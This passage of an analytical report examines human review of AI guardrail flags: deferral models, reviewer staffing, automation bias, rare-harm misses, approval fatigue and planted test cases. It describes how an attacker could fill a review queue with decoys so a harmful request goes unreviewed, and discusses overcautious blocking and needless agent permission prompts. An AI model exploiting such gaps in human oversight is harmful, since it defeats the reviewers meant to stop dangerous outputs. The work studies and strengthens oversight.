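Those methods limit how many cases people receive, but they do not model how long a case waits. Social media companies have had this problem for years. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. If each reviewer judged 200 posts a day on 20 days a month, together they would see 1 post in 1,000, about the share of traffic that the service in the example flags.

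In Lykouris and Weng's model, software immediately decides whether to keep or remove a new post, and that decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it. A wrong decision does damage for every hour that the post would have been visible. The system sends the post for review if the expected damage from leaving the decision alone, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. Suppose software's mistakes on a certain type of post do an average of 0.5 units of damage per post per hour, and posts stay visible for 24 hours. The expected damage is 12 units per post, so with a weight of 1 the system sends another such post while fewer than 12 are waiting.

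Posts with scores farther from the cut-off can deserve review more than posts near it. One type of post might be equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good. Whether software keeps or removes these posts, it loses an average of 0.5 units per post compared with judging each one correctly. Of a second type, 95% might do 2 units of good and 5% do 20 units of harm. These posts do good on average, so software keeps them all, but it loses an average of 1 unit per post. A fixed band of average scores would send the first type to reviewers and might never send the second, which is closer to the cases a guardrail against rare harms must catch.

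Lykouris and Weng study posts that stay visible for up to ℓ periods. They prove that relying on software alone, or sending every post to human reviewers, can lose an amount per period that grows in proportion to ℓ, compared with an idealized plan that also has limited staff. The loss under their rule grows only with the square root of ℓ. Another version of the rule has to learn the damage from reviewers' verdicts, which exist only for posts sent for review, so it reserves one place in the queue for a post whose verdict would be most informative. The proofs assume that reviewers' verdicts are always correct.

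*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that answer questions. A model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree serves as its confidence. The system then compares the expected cost of releasing the answer with the cost of asking an expert. The first is the chance that the answer is wrong times the cost of an error. The second is a fee plus the cost of the extra waiting that one more question adds for those behind it. The cost of asking an expert rises with the length of the queue, so the system may release an answer in a busy hour when it would have sent the same question to an expert in a quiet one.

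In their main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for consulting an expert and 0.03 per step for each question in the queue. At each step, one question arrived and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing one. By their formula, the best policy never defers an answer that is at least 69% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty. If experts answered instantly, that limit would be 75%. The limit falls further as the queue fills, and when all eight places are taken, the system uses the model's answer regardless of its confidence.

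The system does not know at first how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, and it learns whether the model was right only on the questions it defers. If the model happened to do well on the first few, the system could overestimate its accuracy, stop deferring, and never discover the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore make the system assume the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the evidence. This matters most when the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. On a set of medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its answers agreed. On those questions, the excess loss over the best possible policy was 20 to 65 times as large for a policy that took confidence at face value as for the best version of their method.

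In this study, experts never make mistakes and all wrong answers count as equally bad. Under those assumptions, releasing the model's answer when the queue is full is reasonable. In a guardrail, it would let an attacker fill the queue's eight places with harmless decoys and then send a harmful request that no expert would review.

### Tiredness and training also use up capacity

The calculations so far assume that the last review of a shift is as good as the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead makes accuracy depend on how many cases the person has already judged. Accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up, then declines and levels off. In one of the paper's example curves, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls toward 70%. Mou and colleagues made skill depend on time, which the router can't affect. Here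 each deferral tires the reviewer and makes later reviews less useful, so the deferral rule should include that loss.

The router takes the case and the reviewer's workload so far as input, and learns by trial and error in simulated shifts of 100 or 200 images. Training adds a penalty when the number of deferrals goes above an upper limit or below a lower one. On four sets of images, the router was more accurate than the earlier methods at every division of work between person and software. It also did well with reviewers whose pattern of fatigue was not in its training. All the reviewers were simulated, none recovered during a shift, and their accuracy did not depend on how hard an image was. The result therefore supports counting a reviewer's cases but doesn't show how many are too many.

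Collecting training data also takes reviewers' time. Suppose an operator has 10 reviewers and 10,000 labelled requests, and trains a router in the usual way, using every reviewer's verdict on every request. At 15 minutes per verdict, that takes 25,000 hours, equal to 99 days of all the review work in the example. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one expert about each training case, which would reduce the total to 2,500 hours or less.

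Their method picks an expert at random for each case and measures how much the routing rules that still fit the data disagree about sending the case to that expert. The more they disagree, the more likely the method is to ask for the expert's verdict. Verdicts it was unlikely to request count for more in training, which keeps the estimate unbiased. On ten public datasets, the resulting routers were about as accurate as routers trained on every expert's verdicts. The method used 35–40% of the usual number of queries with two experts and less than 30% with more.

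Those experts were also simulated, each always right on one category and guessing on the rest. The method needs the correct answer for every training case, so an operator judging harm would need fewer expert verdicts but would still need a panel to supply those answers.

### What happens to a request while it waits

An operator has to decide what the service does with a request while it waits for a reviewer. The service can hold the answer back, refuse for now, release the answer and review it later, or give a weaker answer. This choice determines how a shortage of reviewers affects safety.

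When flagged requests are held for review, the people who sent them wait. With 11 reviewers on duty, they would wait a total of about 430 hours a day before their reviews began, compared with about 38 hours with 13 reviewers. Nearly all of these people are harmless, and some may have an emergency.

A service that holds requests also needs a time limit, because users will not wait for days. With 10 reviewers on duty, 49 flagged requests a day exceed the team's capacity. If the service handles these automatically when the limit expires, they will include an average of about 0.44 harmful requests a day, or 160 a year. For a serious harm, the expected loss is about 440 units a day if the service allows all 49 and about 490 if it blocks them, so the choice hardly matters. For a catastrophe, the expected loss from allowing them rises to about 440,000, while the loss from blocking them stays at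 about 490. The default for expired requests may therefore be the most important safety decision in the system, even if a programmer sets it to "allow" only because users complain about delays.

Releasing an answer and reviewing it later suits harms that build up over time. Lykouris and Weng can leave a post online while it awaits review, because removing it after an hour prevents the damage it would have done later. Instructions do their harm once somebody has copied them, so later review helps only if the attacker still needs more answers. OpenAI's account reviews are based on the assumption that the attacker does.

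Giving a weaker answer takes no reviewer time. Suppose the service passes its flagged requests to a less capable model, which gives harmless users 70% of the benefit and attackers 5% of the help. If the harm is serious, the total loss is about 3,450 units a day, close to the 3,309 lost with review, and users don't have to wait. If the harm is a catastrophe, the loss is about 453,000 units a day, against 10,000 for blocking. In that case, the weaker model would have to give attackers less than about 0.08% of the help for its answers to cause a smaller loss than refusing. Whether a model meets that standard has to be tested, and a lower score on biology tests isn't enough to show that it does.

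### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic chose the last of these defaults for Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give someone trying to build a weapon help they could not find elsewhere. Classifiers check for protected biology tasks and harmful answers. When one fires, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

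Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked in this way, knowing that most of the affected users were harmless. The company reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. In terms of the cost rule, Anthropic accepted a great many false alarms, each of which did only modest harm because the blocked user still got an answer from Opus 5.

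Anthropic then narrowed the classifier over several weeks. With advice from experts inside and outside the company, staff rewrote the rules defining protected and permitted content and described harmless uses in detail. They used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests that fell back to Opus 5 dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

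If a broad classifier in the example flagged 10,000 requests a day, reviewing them would take 417 people. An 85% drop would reduce that to about 63, saving the work of more than 350 reviewers, provided that the better classifier missed no more harmful requests than before. Anthropic does not publish a miss rate for either version, and its use of "generally" leaves room for some change in that rate. It also does not mention people reviewing individual blocked requests.

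For the remaining blocked research, Anthropic plans to give vetted scientists access. Vetting saves reviewers' time when the same people ask often. If 1,000 researchers each triggered 10 reviews a month, the reviews would take 2,500 hours a month at 15 minutes each. Vetting every researcher once, for two hours, would take 2,000 hours in total. The saving depends on researchers not sharing their accounts, and occasional rechecks would reduce it.

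### A comparison with DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar queue with a much easier default. Their software compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. When it finds a match, an employee can look at the sequence, check who the customer is and decide whether to fill the order.

Suppose a supplier receives 2,000 orders a day. Its software flags 1% of them, and each review takes 30 minutes because someone has to check the customer as well as the sequence. Reviewing the 20 flagged orders takes 10 hours, less than two reviewers' daily work. If the software flagged 5%, the supplier would need about eight reviewers. The number of reviewers needed is the number of daily cases times the share flagged times the time per review, divided by the hours each reviewer works per day. The AI service flags only 0.1% of its cases and spends half as long on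 each review, but it has 500 times as many cases and needs 42 reviewers.

A DNA supplier loses little by holding an order. Making and shipping DNA takes days, so a day-long review may not delay delivery if it runs alongside production. An order that nobody has reviewed doesn't ship. A chatbot user, by contrast, expects an answer within seconds and can often switch to another company's model.

The supplier can also add the cost of reviews to its prices. If a review costs $40, a 1% flag rate adds 40 cents to the average order and a 5% rate adds $2. At the same hourly rate, the AI service's reviews would cost about $20,000 a day, or 2 cents per request, which could be more than the service earns on a typical short answer. An AI company therefore has a commercial reason to replace reviewers with automatic blocking or weaker answers, whatever the effect on safety.

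### Who publishes review volumes

Facebook's figures for posts and reviewers let outsiders estimate the largest share of content that human reviewers could see. AI companies publish less of this kind of data on biological misuse. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent omits the number of accounts its human reviewers judge in normal use. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's fallbacks fell by 85%, but not how many there were before or after the drop.

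Each month, a company could publish how many requests or accounts it flagged, how many a person judged, the median wait, and what happened to those that nobody reached in time. This wouldn't help attackers much. If 42 reviewers handle 1,009 flagged requests a day, each request gets 15 minutes, but with five reviewers, each would get less than two, or most would get no human review.

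## Why reviewers miss harms: automation bias, rarity and fatigue

Reviewers who know their subject and have 15 minutes for each request can still miss harmful ones. In the example so far, they are assumed to catch 80% of the harmful requests they see, regardless of what the software shows them or how rare harmful requests are. Experiments in other fields suggest that both factors affect people's judgment.

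### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by clearing a request about a toxin because the software labelled it routine. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm.

Omission is built into a deferral system because nobody reviews the harmful request that the scorer passes each day. Reviewers can also miss the harm in a flagged case. If the software highlights a harmless sentence about culture conditions, the reviewer may read that sentence and never open the attached file that contains the hazard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes studies in which people who grew tired of searching text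 or images looked only at what the AI had highlighted.

The direction of automation bias depends on what the reviewer sees. In the example, a reviewer who follows a red "possible biological threat" label will block all 1,009 flagged requests, while one who follows a calibrated harm score of 0.009 will clear them all, including the 9 harmful ones.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured errors of commission by asking people to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seven or ten seconds to check features such as the shape of the tail and make a first choice. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change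 their answer. Kahn and colleagues varied at random whether the advice was right.

On the easier pictures, which people could judge correctly by looking carefully, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets when they counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, practice scores and other differences.

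Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI may explain the gap between the cadets and the public, but the groups differed in other ways. The public got only 52% of the practice pictures right, where guessing would have given 50%, while the cadets got 77% right. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so part of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the difference in accuracy, but they also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

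The cadets changed their answers more often when they read that their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two. An operator could give its reviewers similar information, such as the share of flagged items that turn out to be harmful.

People also reject good advice. Both groups failed to switch to the AI's correct answer in about 45% of trials, although the number of trials suggests that this includes people whose first answer already matched the advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

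### Specialists who change a correct answer

Specialists can be misled in their own field too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. More than half of the participants had over 15 years' experience. They judged the images first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumor cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

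In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, agreeing with the AI. In 29, a correct AI estimate led a participant to fix a mistake. The AI still made the estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when participants had only ten seconds.

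Both results can hold because a small change near the cut-off can reverse a verdict, while a large improvement far from it leaves the verdict the same. Harm reviewers also choose between two verdicts, so an operator that measured only average accuracy could miss the verdicts that its software had made wrong. The 7% is uncertain because nobody judged the images twice without the AI. Some of the changes may have occurred because people don't always judge the same image the same way weeks apart.

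Participants gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, 0.44 against 0.55. Under time pressure the weights were 0.48 and 0.50. There were 19 spoiled verdicts both with and without the countdown, but the estimates behind them were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it, a difference that could be chance with so few cases. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt surest of their assisted answers relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the verdict is independent.

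### Checking an AI that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that an AI's answers were correct most of the time but not always. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had picked the right answer to three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's original answer every time would have given 75%.

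The second study gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, showed them answers from the newer GPT-4, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes per question on online research. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it 74%, while GPT-4 got 75%. At the suggested pace, the participants would have spent about 1,700 hours on research in total, yet they were only about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer. After the research, they were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

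None of these people were specialists, and a harm reviewer should know more about the subject. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the participants had probably known things the model did not. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. If it does, a harm reviewer would be left with only the information the model has not seen, such as who the requester is.

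A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came in decision tasks, while teams that created content gained. Taken alone, the studies published in 2022 and 2023 showed no overall difference. An operator should therefore test the reviewer alone, the software alone and the two together on the same cases before assuming that showing reviewers the software's opinion helps.

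### Experts doing their own job

Automation bias does not appear in every experiment. Ziadeh and Knoche found nine studies that reported it and four that did not. All four studies without it tested domain experts on tasks that resembled their real work. In five of the studies that found it, crowd workers judged matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a stranger would commit another crime. Crowd workers who earn more by finishing sooner have little reason to check an AI's advice.

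Two other studies gave experts unfamiliar work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. These groups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the tally is approximate. In the seven studies closest to a professional reviewer's situation, the bias was weak or absent.

The pathology experiment fits this account fairly well, since experts on a realistic task followed wrong advice only occasionally. Guardrail operators should probably not expect their virologists to behave like crowd workers. But the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche compared were not designed to test work in which 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms, and such work might wear down even a motivated expert.

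### Why people miss rare things

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have since observed it in searches for weapons in luggage and cancers in mammograms, and among professional radiologists and airport screeners.

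The usual explanation has two parts. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, and they also need stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, describes the second part. It supposes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of harm, which varies in a bell curve around one average for harmful cases and a lower average for harmless ones. The reviewer objects when the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off. Skill is the distance between the two averages:

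d′ = z(share of harmful cases caught) − z(share of harmless cases blocked)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For the reviewer in the example, d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. A reviewer who becomes more reluctant to object blocks fewer harmless requests and misses more harmful ones, even though their skill hasn't changed. The table shows this for the 1,009 flagged requests, using five reviewers who have the same d′ and differ only in their cut-off. The last column gives the daily loss for a serious harm.

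| Reviewer's cut-off | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set for the lowest expected loss | 88% | 9.9% | 3,040 |
| As in the example | 80% | 5% | 3,309 |
| More reluctant | 60% | 1.3% | 4,740 |
| Shifted as much as in Wolfe's experiment | 46% | 0.5% | 5,950 |
| Set for the fewest errors | 26% | 0.1% | 7,700 |

Reviewers can miss most harms without being careless, as the bottom row shows. With only 9 harmful requests among 1,009, a reviewer who wanted to be right as often as possible would object only to the most obvious ones and miss about three-quarters of the harmful requests. The service needs reviewers to behave as in the top row, but a manager who ranks them by overall accuracy would push them toward the bottom row.

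In the fourth row, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to a shift of 0.95 standard deviations, if skill stays the same. The same shift would lower the example reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 46%. This is an illustration, and the real shift for people who judge written requests could be much smaller.

### From pictures to written requests

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking for objects in pictures. Kunar and colleagues, for instance, inserted cancers that untrained people could recognize once they looked at them. But a harm reviewer may read every word of a request and still not know whether it is dangerous. Stopping a search early probably matters most when there is a lot to search, such as a long attachment or months of account history.

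Judging short requests one at a time is more like classification than search, and rarity can have the opposite effect in classification tasks. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, they began to include milder examples in it. When participants did learn the right answers, repeated confirmation that the rare category was absent taught them to expect its absence, and they became stricter about what they put in it, as in the search experiments.

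Feedback also mattered in some realistic searches. Caruso and colleagues report that people looking for road hazards missed more of the rare ones only when they received feedback. The same was true of novices and experts looking for a type of abnormal blood cell.

Harm reviewers seldom learn whether a verdict was right, so Wolfe's 30% miss rate may be too pessimistic for them, and some may start to treat ordinary research as dangerous. The little feedback they do get is lopsided, because a blocked scientist may appeal but an attacker who gets an answer says nothing. Reviewers who hear only about wrong blocks would probably become more willing to clear requests.

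The experiments also use higher prevalence than a guardrail faces. Caruso and colleagues collected 62 comparisons from 29 publications and counted anything from 1% to 30% as low prevalence. In the example, 0.9% of flagged requests are harmful, which is just below that range. A reviewer who judges 24 of them a day would see a harmful one about once in five working days. If the scorer flagged 10,000 requests a day to catch the same 9 attacks, the reviewer would see one about once in 46 working days. Experiments in the 1% to 30% range don't show how people would perform at that rate.

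### Approval fatigue

People who supervise AI agents face the same problem when an agent keeps asking them for permission. Nearly every step it proposes is harmless, so after a while the user clicks "approve" without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. Each careless approval that does no visible damage reinforces the habit, much as feedback makes people more reluctant to report rare targets.

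A high approval rate does not show that users have stopped reading. If one prompt in 1,000 would do damage, a user who reads everything and never makes a mistake approves 99.9% of prompts, and one who reads nothing approves 100%. To tell them apart, an operator has to know whether they approved the dangerous prompts, but each user sees too few of these to be judged individually.

The number of needless prompts is easier to measure and to reduce. Safety Sentry's test results imply 51 interruptions per 1,000 office actions that need no question, compared with 135 for Claude Opus 4.7. If reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, the user would spend 17 minutes reading prompts from Safety Sentry and 45 minutes reading those from Opus 4.7. Users can reduce the number further by giving standing permission for some actions, such as reading any file in a folder. Nobody checks those actions, so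 the permission has to cover only steps that could do little harm even if an attacker controlled the agent.

Professional overseers can also lose interest. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had four groups of three people, drawn from psychology and computer science, check an AI system's grading of student tests. Each group had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted clear responsibilities and contact with other overseers.

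Those were short workshops about what overseers want, and they did not measure whether the preferred methods catch more errors. Looking for typical mistakes would also do little against a new type of attack. Still, frustrated reviewers are likely to leave, and a service that needs 59 specialists may struggle to replace them.

### Planting test cases

Airport security has a partial remedy for the rarity of real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the Threat Image Projection system, which inserts fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test. Those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

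Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback to every 250 ordinary ones raised the share of real targets students found, whether the extra displays came in one block or were scattered through the task. False alarms stayed at around 2% or below. The scattered extra displays all contained a target, so targets appeared in 25% of all displays in that version of the task.

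Further experiments showed limits to this benefit. When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most at finding whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that their eyes went to shapes that resembled the planted target, and that they did not examine more of the display. The improvement seemed to come from the belief that targets were common, and feedback was not the main cause.

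In the example service, raising the share of harmful requests in the queue from 0.9% to 10% would take about 102 planted requests a day. Reviewing them would add 25 hours of work a day, which would require about four more reviewers. Reaching the 25% share in Becker and colleagues' experiment would take 324 planted requests a day and a total of 13 to 14 additional reviewers.

Even the smaller number, 102 planted requests a day, would let the operator measure the team's daily catch rate to within about 8 percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 60% would be obvious by the next morning. Real traffic wouldn't reveal the catch rate, only a small drop in the number of harmful requests blocked, which the operator could mistake for a lull in attacks. A single reviewer would see only two or three planted requests a day, so measuring one person as precisely would take about 40 working days.

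If the benefit works for text as it does for letters, planted requests modelled on last year's attacks would make reviewers better at catching those attacks, but could draw their attention away from new kinds of attack. Testers would have to keep inventing new planted requests, including some with the hazard hidden in an attachment. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted requests, for example because they come from accounts without a history, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

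### Changing how readily reviewers object

Managers can also try to make reviewers more willing to object. Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block of images, the researchers falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers than those who received no feedback, but they raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell images with cancer from images without it did not measurably change. Telling people they were doing better than average had no effect.

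For a serious harm, that shift would save the service money until reviewers reached the top row of the table. A company that lied to its reviewers would soon lose their trust, but it could give them true figures from planted cases. The content of the feedback also matters. When Kunar and colleagues gave false feedback about both misses and false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose.

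Appeals to conscience had mixed results. Participants who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer rare letters on a screen, but no fewer cancers in mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers. Kunar and colleagues suspect that a mammogram already motivates people more than a screen of letters. Biologists who screen for pandemic risks may need such reminders even less.

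Becker and colleagues list several other ideas that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect in search experiments: forced delays before answering, displays split into two halves, and live warnings about areas the searcher had not looked at. Filming the participants didn't remove it either. So an operator has little reason to expect fewer misses from making its reviewers wait ten seconds before they can click "clear".

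### Hiding the software's opinion

If the software's recommendation misleads reviewers, the simplest remedy is to let them judge first. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view, and that judging first can lead to more accurate decisions. Judging first does not remove the bias, because the cadets, the pathologists and Recchia and colleagues' participants all gave their own answer first, and some still abandoned a correct one.

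A stricter version hides the software's prediction and tells reviewers only that it deferred. In 2022, Bondi and colleagues reported that people judged deferred cases more accurately when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. Whether this helps with harm judgments depends on what reviewers take deferral to mean. Reviewers who think the software could not decide have reason to look carefully, but those who think the case was flagged by a system whose flags are wrong 99% of the time may dismiss it quickly.

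Hiding the harm score also discards information. In the example, the flagged requests with the highest scores are about 12 times as likely to be harmful as those with the lowest, so a reviewer who knew the score could reasonably demand less evidence before blocking a high-scoring request. The service can ask the reviewer for a verdict without showing the score, then combine the two in software, so that the reviewer cannot anchor on the score but the final decision still uses it.

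Reviewers could also read the strongest case for each verdict. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half the participants saw the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. These participants moved less toward the model's answer, with their odds in its favor rising about 2.9 times, compared with 5 times for the others. They were also right more often when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy was similar, at 73% and 69%, and the difference could be chance. When missing one harmful request is as bad as 100 wrong blocks, better performance on the model's mistakes could matter more than overall accuracy. But the finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs another test.

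### Two reviewers

Psychologists disagree about whether a second reader helps people find rare targets. Kunar and colleagues say it reduced the low-prevalence effect, while Becker and colleagues call the evidence mixed and warn that a second reader may cost too much.

In the example, the value of a second reviewer depends on the reviewers' cut-off. Suppose the second reviewer sees every request that the first one clears, and the service blocks a request if either objects. If their mistakes are independent and each catches 80% of harmful requests, the pair catches 96%, but wrong blocks nearly double and the number of reviews rises from 1,009 to about 1,960. The daily loss for a serious harm is about 3,300 units, the same as with one reviewer. If rarity has made both reviewers more reluctant to object, so that each catches only 60%, adding the second reviewer cuts the loss from about 4,740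 to 3,690. Double review is therefore most useful for a team whose results on planted cases have declined.

These figures are too favorable if the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Both work in the same queue and expect almost no attacks, so a second reviewer who is also used to harmless requests is a weak check. Hiding the first verdict prevents the second reviewer from simply agreeing with it. Showing each reviewer different evidence, such as the text of the request for one and the account history for the other, might make their errors more independent.

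### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias in its rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include some used in hiring, education and policing. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. A chatbot's biology filter probably falls outside the high-risk class, but Article 14 is still a useful standard of comparison.

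Awareness of automation bias may not be enough. Recchia and colleagues told their freelancers that the AI would sometimes be wrong, but the freelancers still did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Article 14 sets no limit on how many errors an overseer may miss, so a company could teach its reviewers about automation bias and install a stop button without ever measuring how many errors they catch.

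Faas and colleagues cite a more demanding standard, under which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, self-control and the right motivation. Self-control includes not being too tired to judge. Article 14 deals mainly with power and knowledge, so employers have to address tiredness and boredom with shorter shifts or more varied work.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This double review protects people from false matches. Requiring two people to agree before a service may block a request would likewise reduce wrong blocks, but it would also increase misses.

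### How many harmful requests get through

The scorer passes one of the day's 10 harmful requests and flags the other nine. If reviewers catch 80% of those nine, they release 1.8, so 2.8 get through and the system stops 72%. If their catch rate falls to 60%, they release 3.6, so 4.6 get through and the system stops 54%. The table compares these results with double review and with blocking every flagged request.

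| Arrangement | Passed by the scorer | Released by reviewers | Total per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, catching 80% | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 50 |
| One reviewer, catching 60% | 1 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 13 |
| Two independent reviewers, each catching 80% | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 98 |
| Two independent reviewers, each catching 60% | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 25 |
| No reviewer, block all flagged requests | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |

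The second row looks better than the first if you track only complaints from blocked users, which would fall by about three-quarters. But the number of harmful requests that get through would rise by nearly two-thirds.

Even perfect reviewers would still leave one harmful request a day uncaught, because the scorer never sends it to them. A more sensitive scorer could send them more of the harmful requests, but it would also flag more harmless ones, making harm rarer in their queue. Suppose it caught 9.5 harmful requests a day instead of 9 and flagged 10,000 harmless ones instead of 1,000. If the reviewers' catch rate then fell below about 76%, they would stop fewer harmful requests than before while checking about ten times as many requests.

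If reviewers wrongly block 5% of harmless flagged requests, review remains better for a serious harm than allowing or blocking every flagged request, as long as reviewers catch more than about 17% of the harmful ones. For a catastrophe, blocking every flagged request was already better when reviewers caught 80%. If an operator uses reviewers anyway at the service that receives one harmful request per decade, a fall in their catch rate from 80% to 60% raises the yearly chance that a harmful request gets through from 2.8% to 4.5%. Without planted test cases, the operator might not learn of the fall for decades.
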